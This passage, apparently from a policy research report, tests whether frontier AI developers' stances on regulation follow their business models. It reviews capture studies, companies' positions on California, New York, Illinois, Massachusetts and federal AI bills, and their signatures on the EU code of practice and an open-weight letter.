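Interviews can reveal private conduct that a questionnaire misses. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with a current and a former congressional staffer, five researchers, and people at ten think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

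Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and at least two of them doubted that it was happening. An executive at an American think tank thought developers were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet turned their models into profitable products. This reason is less convincing now that OpenAI and Anthropic have large businesses to protect. An economist at another think tank thought such barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. This argument still applies to paperwork requirements, but not to a rule that bans a business model.

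Interviewees disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation:

- A policy analyst thought some companies could sincerely want to protect public health and safety.
- The leader of a think tank agreed that some support may be genuine, but warned that more self-interested companies can exploit it.
- Grantmakers at a foundation thought large companies may support a rule for political advantage when their competitors are doing something unpopular.
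- The former congressional staffer thought large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

The staffer's account comes closest to describing an expected cost advantage. But all four accounts are outsiders' inferences about motives, and the interviewees did not have to support them with evidence about particular bills.

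The low count of three is also hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees for their expertise and through referrals, not at random, so three out of 17 can't be used to estimate the share of companies that seek an advantage. It does suggest that these experts were not thinking mainly of capture in its popular sense, even though the interviewers were asking them about capture. Other counts, such as ten interviews for academic research and nine for companies' control of information, partly reflect the method, because the interviewers showed each person a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

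They warn that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. If so, a dataset of public statements will count some opponents as supporters.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, political contributions, exaggerating what a technology can do and disregarding existing laws. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, and only 11 of the articles contained none.

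The way Birhane and her co-authors chose the articles explains part of that result. They drew 25 at random from a collection of articles about capture or the regulation of AI that experts had compiled. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. These figures don't show how common lobbying is, and the researchers state that they did not set out to measure the extent of capture.

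Deciding what counted as an instance was also difficult. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, had at least one mechanism in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final list, leaving out cases where either thought the evidence insufficient. Another team might well have reached a total other than 249.

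The main limitation for the capture hypothesis is that the list of mechanisms doesn't distinguish between asking for strict rules and asking for weak ones. Lobbying for licensing and lobbying against it would be counted the same way. Birhane and colleagues also use "Big AI" for a group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose commercial interests conflict. The two most common arguments they found were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 per cent of articles, and that it creates red tape, in 15 per cent. Both are arguments for less regulation, which is consistent with what most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared, but neither is evidence that companies ask for strict rules to hurt competitors.

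### Whether companies win by supplying information

Regulators know less about AI models than the companies that build them. According to one theory of industry influence, information capture, companies gain control of decisions by supplying more technical material than others can match.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this theory on comments sent to US federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing comments under two pages, near-identical comments from mass campaigns and files without usable text. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand.

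Businesses' comments cited fewer sources than those of any other type of organisation, which is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence. Only individuals cited fewer sources overall. For comments of equal length, trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society organisations 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which most often cited websites.

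Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work either. Thirty-eight commenters made 55 per cent of all self-citations, and only ten of those commenters were businesses. However, 64 per cent of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

These results weaken the argument that companies win through public comments alone. They do not rule out information capture, because a citation count is a poor measure of information. A developer could, without citing anything, describe its own unpublished safety tests, whose results regulators would find hard to get elsewhere. Tran and her co-authors also left out reports attached to comments and had no data on what companies told officials in private.

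The business category is also broad. It covers any company that commented, including those that only use AI, so the figures describe business in general better than they describe frontier developers. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses, which Tran and colleagues interpret as a division of labour. If a company leaves its detailed legal objections to an association, its own comment will look milder than its full position.

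It is also uncertain how much comments achieve. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court. But Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, disproportionately influence final rules. Tran and colleagues did not record which policies each comment supported, so their data can't be used to test whether companies' positions match their business models.

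### Sorting developers by business model

None of the four studies above compared closed-API developers, open-weight developers, cloud partners and smaller labs. Tallberg and colleagues separated technology from other sectors, and Tran and colleagues separated businesses from universities and other organisations. Wei and colleagues and Birhane and colleagues studied the industry's methods of influence.

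Responses to the White House's 2025 consultation on its AI Action Plan are a more promising source. There were over 10,000 of them (Carvao, 2025, *People Have Spoken About Trump's AI Plan*). *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) combined human reading of submissions with automated text analysis, and compared groups that included large technology companies, venture capital firms, universities and civil society. It found that the private sector broadly favoured American leadership and light-touch regulation, but was "far from monolithic".

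The shared preference for light regulation fits both explanations, since a company might want light rules because they cost less to follow or because its leaders think the danger is exaggerated. The disagreements are more useful, but they could reflect business models, beliefs, or the difference between building AI and investing in it. Carvão and colleagues also brought beliefs into the analysis by placing the groups within a typology of views about AI, but a view inferred from a submission is not independent of the position taken in it.

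The US government's 2024 consultation on open model weights covered the issue on which the interests of open-weight and closed-API developers conflict most directly. A researcher could classify each developer by its main source of revenue before reading its response, then have a second person score the responses without knowing the classifications. Classifying the developers first would prevent the researcher from changing the category of a company such as Google to fit its answers.

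Such a study could be small. If 75 per cent of closed-API developers and 25 per cent of open-weight developers support a limit on open weights, a sample of 15 to 20 developers of each type would give roughly an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. There aren't that many frontier developers, but a consultation can also attract start-ups with the same business models. The start-ups' answers would be an imperfect guide to frontier developers' positions, since many frontier rules would not apply to start-ups.

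The sample would also depend on who chose to respond. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied a lot with how each government asked for comments. In Australia, it counted 106 firms, or 23.7 per cent of respondents. Companies that respond may have more at stake than those that don't, which would make business model look like a stronger predictor than it is.

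Even if companies split clearly over open weights, their motives would remain uncertain, because a closed-API developer worried about AI risk might support restrictions out of either belief or commercial interest. A study would therefore also need companies' responses to rules that such a developer's beliefs would favor but its commercial interests would oppose, such as testing requirements that apply only to large developers.

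## Company positions on American bills

Since 2024, American legislators have proposed several rules that a developer worried about catastrophe should favour because of its beliefs but resist because of its commercial interests. Developers have responded with letters, testimony and positions registered with committees. Their trade associations have also responded, often more harshly, so a company's own position and its association's have to count as separate evidence.

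### SB 1047 in California

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 (2024) was the first prominent American bill to make frontier developers responsible for preventing catastrophes. The June version covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

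Before training such a model, developers would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Before release, they would have had to assess the model, add safeguards, and withhold it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2028, they would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

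When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the cloud provider had to identify the customer, ask what the computing was for, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the training down. It also had to publish a uniform price schedule, which could have been awkward for cloud companies that invest in developers and sell them computing power.

Two groups' positions are easy to predict from their business models. Cloud partners would be expected to oppose the bill because of its customer checks and pricing rule, and open-weight developers because of its requirements for handling modified copies of their models.

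That second problem was worst in the early drafts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the March version, which required developers to consider, before training, whether a model might have hazardous capabilities, including any that would appear only after outside experts modified it. A company that publishes its weights can hardly rule out such capabilities.

By June, legislators had limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, and the Assembly committee told the "open source community" not to worry about kill switches in downloaded models. But a developer still had to take reasonable steps to stop modified copies from causing critical harm. A copy remained the original developer's responsibility until somebody retrained it with at least 3 × 10^25 calculations. That is 30 per cent of the bill's compute threshold, and would cost about $30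 million if reaching the full threshold costs $100 million. Hardly anyone who downloads a model spends that much on it, so Meta would have stayed responsible for nearly every modified copy of any Llama model large enough to be covered.

Meta objected that the bill would discourage companies from publishing weights, because they would have to answer for what others did with the models. It formally registered only "concerns", which the five-step scale would class as neutral, although the letter was plainly hostile. Google registered as opposed unless the bill was amended. Both positions fit the prediction.

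OpenAI's opposition to the bill is more informative, because the popular version of the capture hypothesis predicts that a closed-API developer would welcome a bill so awkward for open-weight competitors. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set rules for frontier models because they concern national security.

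OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits the more careful commercial prediction, which accounts for thresholds. The bill exempted nearly every small developer, so OpenAI would have paid for compliance without gaining much from the burden on others. Meta was the main competitor that the bill would have hurt more than OpenAI, and hurting one competitor may not have been worth the cost of compliance.

Start-ups and their investors also opposed the bill, although few of them would ever have trained a covered model. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator and more than 100 start-ups sent a letter arguing that the law should punish people who misuse a model, not those who build it. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill's thresholds could shift and catch start-ups later. Starting in 2027, regulators could have changed the compute threshold, but only legislators could have changed the $100 million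 minimum training cost, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out. Training costs were rising so fast that some start-ups might still have reached that minimum.

The AI Alliance, an association that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI, and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, objected to the bill mostly out of concern for open-weight models. That concern explains the start-ups' opposition better than compliance costs do. Many start-ups build products on free models, so anything that discourages Meta from publishing weights raises their costs. Commercial interest therefore explains their position, but only if it includes effects on a company's suppliers as well as its own compliance costs. The industry was not unanimous. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee had counted "a host of tech companies" among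 the bill's supporters.

Anthropic took a middle position, which changed over time. In July 2024 it registered as "support if amended" and asked legislators to penalise developers after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. It also asked them to drop the proposed state agency, the customer checks required of cloud providers, which it said duplicated federal requirements, and the pricing rule, which it said was irrelevant to catastrophic risk. Removing the checks and the pricing rule would have helped Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power.

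In August, legislators dropped the agency and greatly narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain and still found parts of the bill concerning. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. The letter is neutral on the scale, although some of the bill's supporters have treated it as an endorsement.

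Both explanations can account for Anthropic's conduct. A worried company might remove the parts it considered unworkable and accept the rest, while a self-interested one might weaken a bill it expected to pass and then take credit for tolerating it. Neither explanation easily predicts the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, which saw the same amendments and kept opposing the bill.

Elon Musk came out in favour a few days later, writing that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. His company xAI was training models large enough to fall under it, so he was endorsing regulation of his own business. He had also warned about AI for years. But he was suing OpenAI at the time, and xAI was behind OpenAI, so he had reason to like a law that might slow the leaders. His endorsement was also a social media post, which commits a company to less than a formal letter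 does.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required far less of developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls it a "very light-touch approach". A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. The law doesn't set a standard for the framework to meet. Developers below the revenue threshold only have to publish a short transparency report and report incidents.

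Legislators made substantial concessions to the bill's opponents. The committee's list of changes shows that they dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also let developers keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view.

Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless it was amended, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last changes.

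OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had made a safety agreement with the federal government or signed the European Union's code of practice. Since SB 53 would then have had little effect on OpenAI, the letter is best scored as "opposed unless amended". Meta waited until the bill had passed the legislature, then called it a step in the right direction, with room for improvement. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

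Neither closed-API developer was indifferent to the requirement to publish safety frameworks, although commercially they had little reason to care because complying costs so little. Anthropic's support is only weak evidence that it believed in the requirement, because it was already publishing a safety framework and long reports on its models, and SB 53 accepts such a report as the required disclosure. The timing of its endorsement is slightly stronger evidence, because it came three days after the amendments of 5 September, when the higher threshold had already exempted most of the small rivals that the law might have burdened.

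OpenAI's resistance is the harder of the two to explain by costs. It already published documents similar to those SB 53 requires, so the bill would have added almost nothing to its expenses. It may have cared more about the precedent, since a first state law makes a second easier to pass, and legislators can later amend a mild law to make it stricter.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As passed, it barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. CCIA, the AI Alliance and the local association Tech:NYC, which between them represented Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, opposed it.

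Anthropic took no official position on the bill as passed. Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, publicly criticised it, partly because large fines for minor violations might endanger smaller companies. His complaint counts against the theory that Anthropic wants regulation in order to burden smaller companies, but only weakly, because large companies often mention small ones when they dislike a rule. In December 2025, after the governor and legislators agreed to bring the law closer to California's, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it, but by then doing so required no sacrifice.

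### The Illinois bills

The two companies disagreed most sharply in 2026, over legislation in Illinois. SB 3444 offered frontier developers a liability shield for models that cost more than $100 million to train. If such a model contributed to a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion of property damage, its developer would not be liable as long as it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

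OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, saying it concentrated on serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, and Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

OpenAI's support fits a commercial explanation very well, but not the theory of raising rivals' costs. The shield was closer to the subsidies in Stigler's list of what industries seek from the state, and only developers of very expensive models would have received it. Anthropic was among those developers, so by opposing the bill it turned down protection against the largest claims it could ever face. That makes its opposition a costly signal, an act that supports a stated belief and that a company would avoid if it did not hold the belief. But if Anthropic thought the bill would fail anyway, opposing it had little expected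 cost and earned good publicity.

In Illinois, Anthropic preferred SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to have outside auditors review them. The state instead enacted SB 315, which created its yearly compliance audit. The audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's late November 2026 survey of frontier AI laws. OpenAI now wants other states to copy the Illinois law.

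A simple commercial prediction is that a closed-API developer would oppose audits that apply only to large developers. Both companies' positions in Illinois contradict this. Those positions may still serve their commercial interests, because an audit against a company's own framework is cheap, and a developer that expects stricter rules elsewhere has good reason to promote a mild rule as the national model.

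### Two Californian bills on auditors

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two California bills about who may check AI systems. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813 would have the state approve private organisations that assess AI developers. The bill's first version, from 2025, offered certified developers a legal defence against some injury claims.

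It is unclear what position a company's business model would predict on these bills. Both deal mainly with the supply of trustworthy auditors, which a company might want because it worries about safety or because it sells to cautious customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both support the bills, which means that OpenAI accepts outside checks in principle and narrows the companies' disagreement to what auditors may examine and how often.

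### The Massachusetts proposal

Just after midnight on 24 July 2026, Massachusetts senators passed a $575.4 million economic development package that included AI rules, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The rules would require a yearly compliance audit, like the one in Illinois, and outside evaluations every 120 days. Evaluators would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or to cause $1 billion or more in property damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development, Ryan reports.

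Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine. He warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators feared.

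Fowler's worry about delay has some merit, because repeated outside testing takes researchers' time and requires access to sensitive systems. But the state could not stop a release, so any delay would have to come from the company, which might, for instance, hold a model back while evaluators were still examining it. A company confident in its tests would have less reason to wait.

OpenAI has said it prefers the Illinois model, so its position on the proposal counts as "opposed unless amended." Google also opposed the proposal, so only Anthropic took a position that its business model did not predict. No published estimate shows whether the evaluations would cost Anthropic less than its competitors.

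The proposal does not seem to have become law. Tam lists frontier laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut but none in Massachusetts. Governor Maura Healey had left AI rules out of her own version of the package, and both she and the House still had to accept the Senate's. When the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, six legislators negotiate a compromise that both chambers must then pass, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026).

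### Preemption

These state bills would matter less if Congress overrode them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Technology companies kept pushing for Congress to override state laws, and by May 2026 they were increasingly lobbying for a single federal standard, according to analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

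OpenAI and Meta have supported preemption of state AI laws. Google has asked for preemption together with a light federal framework, and lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed the Senate to keep the moratorium. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and Amodei wrote in a newspaper article that it was too blunt.

A single, weak federal law would suit all four companies' business models, so their positions on preemption are better evidence of their motives than of differences between those models. OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed with each other despite earning their money in quite different ways, and Anthropic disagreed with them even though its business model is much like OpenAI's.

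Anthropic would accept narrow preemption of state law in return for a very strong federal standard. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, cited federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as precedents (remarks reproduced in Mowshowitz). States would keep their child protection and whistleblower laws and their ordinary liability law. This position stops short of outright opposition to preemption, and Anthropic's draft federal bill put the company "on the defensive" when it leaked (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*).

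### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, combines audits with preemption. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) gives that date, and *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), published the same day, confirms it. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives June for an Obernolte bill on frontier models, probably because he and Trahan published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June and later split it into separate bills.

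The June draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo an audit every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, it would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law.

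The July bill has more levels of requirements. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the political newsletter amuseonx, reports that large developers would face a yearly audit of compliance with their own frameworks. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. The newsletter warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could effectively bar new competitors. This version of the capture argument is weak because a new lab would be far below the threshold for needing an assessor.

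CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI backed the bill's outside audits, though not the whole bill. That counts against the simple commercial prediction, as in Illinois. But OpenAI could have at least two commercial reasons for its support. It might accept federal audits in exchange for getting rid of state laws. It might also prefer private auditors to the mandatory government review that another congressman, Josh Gottheimer, was promoting at the same time.

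A revised bill may help to separate these motives. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan began reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Under that version, OpenAI would face both federal audits and any stricter state evaluations. If OpenAI still supported the audits, preemption could not have been its main reason for supporting them.

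### OpenAI and Anthropic as a matched pair

OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest thing the industry has to a controlled comparison. They make money in the same way, and both far exceed every threshold in these bills. If business model determined a company's position, the two should almost always agree.

The two companies have both taken clear positions on seven measures and disagreed on five: SB 1047, SB 53, SB 3444, the Massachusetts proposal and the 2025 moratorium. Anthropic was on the stricter side each time. They agreed on SB 813 and AB 1405. A single difference between the companies could explain all five disagreements, but the comparison still shows that "closed-API developer" is too broad a category to predict a company's position on a bill.

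A defender of the commercial explanation can reply that the two businesses differ, especially in their exposure to lawsuits. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, while Anthropic earned most of its income from businesses. In August 2025, for example, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

This reply explains companies' positions on some bills much better than on others. It fits SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for harm, and OpenAI's greater tolerance of the Illinois audits, which don't create that liability. It may also fit the Massachusetts bill, because people suing a developer could quote an evaluator's published findings against it.

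This reply fits SB 3444 less well than one might expect. The bill's liability shield covered only catastrophes, so it would not have helped OpenAI in a lawsuit over the death of a single user. Having more users does raise the chance that one of them will try something catastrophic, but a would-be attacker could just as well use Claude. The reply doesn't explain the companies' positions on SB 53 at all, because only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties under that law, and the maximum is trivial for OpenAI.

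Lawsuits also explain only half of the disagreement. If Anthropic has less to fear from them than OpenAI does, it should oppose strict rules less, but that doesn't give it a reason to campaign for evaluations every 120 days.

Anthropic might have a commercial reason to support mandatory testing, if testing helps sell AI to cautious businesses. It might even have opposed the liability shield to protect its customers, since victims who cannot sue the developer may sue the company that used the model. But businesses that operate across the country generally dislike following different rules in every state, so Anthropic's customers would probably have welcomed the moratorium that it opposed.

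The commercial differences therefore account for part of the pattern, but not all of it. An analyst who knew them in advance would have predicted more positions correctly. But explaining every disagreement commercially requires citing lawsuits for one bill, customers for the next and fear of precedent for a third. That flexibility makes the explanation hard to refute, which is a reason to trust it less.

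### Investors and trade associations

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and gain when it does well. Yet both belong to CCIA, which opposed the RAISE Act and opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, while Anthropic supported SB 53. In Massachusetts, Google itself opposed a proposal that Anthropic was promoting.

Investors evidently don't dictate Anthropic's policy. Google's stake, about 14 per cent in early 2025, carried no voting rights. Amazon and Google may also consider the investment minor compared with their own models and data centres, which the same laws would affect.

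A trade association's position is a poor substitute for a member's own. CCIA represents Amazon, Google and Meta, and a member that is indifferent to a bill may let the others decide CCIA's position. Counting CCIA's opposition to SB 53 as Google's and Amazon's would add two opponents that may not have asked CCIA to oppose the bill. Ignoring associations would also be a mistake, because companies can leave it to them to raise unpopular objections.

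### Positions by company and bill

The table lists companies' own positions separately from those of associations. A dash means the company has no score for that bill, though it may have had an opinion. The last column gives the result for the simple business-model prediction.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Trade associations | Did the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
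| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Opposed | Support if amended, then neutral | Opposed unless amended | Registered concerns | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and AI Alliance opposed | Yes for Google and Meta; for OpenAI only after allowing for the threshold |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Opposed unless amended | Supported | – | Mild praise after passage | Chamber of Progress opposed; CCIA and TechNet opposed unless amended | No: it predicted indifference |
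| RAISE Act (New York, as passed in June 2025) | – | Neutral, with criticism | – | – | CCIA, AI Alliance and Tech:NYC opposed | Unclear |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Supported | Opposed | – | – | – | Unclear for closed-API developers |
| SB 3261 (Illinois, 2026) | – | Supported | – | – | – | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Supports as a model for other states | – | – | – | – | No |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Supported | Supported | – | – | – | Unclear |
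| Massachusetts proposal (2026) | Opposed unless amended | Supported | Opposed | – | – | Yes for OpenAI and Google; no for Anthropic |
| Preemption without a strong federal standard | Supported | Opposed | Supported, with a light federal framework | Supported | CCIA and TechNet supported | Yes for all but Anthropic |
| FRONTIER Act (federal, 2026) | Supported the audits only | – | – | – | – | No, on the audits |

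## Which companies signed the European code and the open-weight letter

As the dashes in that table show, companies choose which bills to comment on, and bills change while companies are commenting on them. A call for signatures gives a cleaner comparison because every company either signs the same text or doesn't. Most frontier developers have had to decide whether to sign two such texts, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) and an American open letter of July 2026 against restricting open-weight models.

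If commercial interests drive decisions to sign, companies should divide more sharply over the letter than over the code. General safety duties are a small burden for most developers, but restrictions on open weights would threaten some companies' main product and protect others from competition.

### What signing the code involves

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, whether or not they sign the code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way.

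The code has three chapters:

- Transparency. The developer documents each model on a standard form.
- Copyright. The developer adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Safety and security. The developer follows set practices for managing "systemic risks", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. Only the few companies that build such models need this chapter.

Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that don't sign the code lose the legal certainty signatories get. Bertuzzi (2025) adds in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

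A company could easily sign the European code for convenience, though it would be too strong to say it was forced to. Its signature therefore doesn't show that it wanted the AI Act or would support a similar law elsewhere. It may be what Meckling calls hedging. Within weeks, OpenAI also tried to use its signature in California, asking the state to treat companies that had signed the code as compliant with SB 53.

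### Who signed the code

The Commission lists 21 full signatories. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere, IBM, ServiceNow, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, WRITER and eight less prominent firms: AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias. Many of the smaller companies have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, so their signatures are weak evidence of how they would like governments to regulate frontier AI.

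Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. TechInformed reports that xAI called the rest of the code "overreach". Meta rejected the whole code as too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path".

xAI's partial signature is more informative than most of the full ones, because it separates safety duties from everything else in the code. xAI accepted the chapter written specifically for the most powerful models and turned down the two that apply to every developer. That fits Musk's long record of warnings about AI. It would also fit a company that expected the copyright rules to cost it more than the safety rules. Meta could have made the same choice and didn't, which suggests that copyright was not its only objection.

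The list of signatories to the European code has changed slightly over time. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025, while an early copy of the European Commission's list has 28. Eight small firms on the early copy, including Accexible and Lawise, are missing from a later copy, and AI Studio Delta has been added. The Commission's list gives no reason for the changes, but the eight may have withdrawn, gone out of business or turned out not to need the code. Both copies include the same frontier developers.

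### Whether open-weight developers refused

Open-weight developers don't control copies of their models, so duties to manage a model's risks should be harder for them to meet. The commercial explanation therefore predicts that they would be the ones not to sign the European code.

At first sight, open-weight developers were less likely to sign the European code. Ten of the companies classified at the start remain after excluding Reflection, which was still a young start-up in 2025. Seven of the ten signed, and the three that didn't (Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek) are all open-weight developers. Only four of the ten are open-weight developers, so if the three non-signers were picked at random, all three would be open-weight developers in 4 of the 120 possible combinations, or 1 time in 30.

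But two of the three are Chinese, and as TechInformed noted, no Chinese company signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek may have stayed out because of their nationality, their small business in Europe or distrust of European regulators. Their silence also differs from a public refusal, which only Meta made. Without the Chinese companies, eight developers remain, two of which publish weights, and the only non-signer is one of those two. That would happen by chance one time in four, so it is very weak evidence.

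Mistral also publishes open-weight models, and it signed the code in full, although it had lobbied in 2023 for lighter rules on models like its own. Smaller signatories such as Black Forest Labs and Pleias publish model weights too, so a developer can release weights and still accept the code.

Mistral may still have had a commercial reason to sign. It is a French company selling to European businesses and governments, and those customers may care that it follows a code the Commission has approved. Meta, which made its money from advertising, had less to gain from that approval. This is a reasonable explanation of the difference, but it depends on who the customers are and where they live, not on the companies' publishing their weights, which both did.

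Meta's later conduct supports the same conclusion. It has since moved its leading models to closed access, which should have removed any objection based on open weights, but it still hasn't signed the code. A general dislike of European regulation would explain this better than a concern about open weights, though Meta may also just be reluctant to reverse a public refusal.

### The start-ups' letter

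The open-weight letter grew out of alarm over Chinese competition. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of their price. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration could ban the most advanced Chinese models, a move that might lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. A White House official called such reports "baseless speculation".

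On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a newly formed group of American start-up founders, responded to the reports by writing to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Cui Bono*, a Substack article on the dispute, reports that 179 start-ups backed the letter.

Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA': startups pressionam Trump contra restrições sobre modelos da China* (2026) reports that the founders wanted American developers to be free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. They would let federal agencies set stricter conditions for models controlled by foreign adversaries, but only in government systems and critical infrastructure. Running a Chinese model on American servers, or retraining it, should not trigger those conditions. The founders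 argued that a broader ban would protect incumbents and act as a tax on intelligence.

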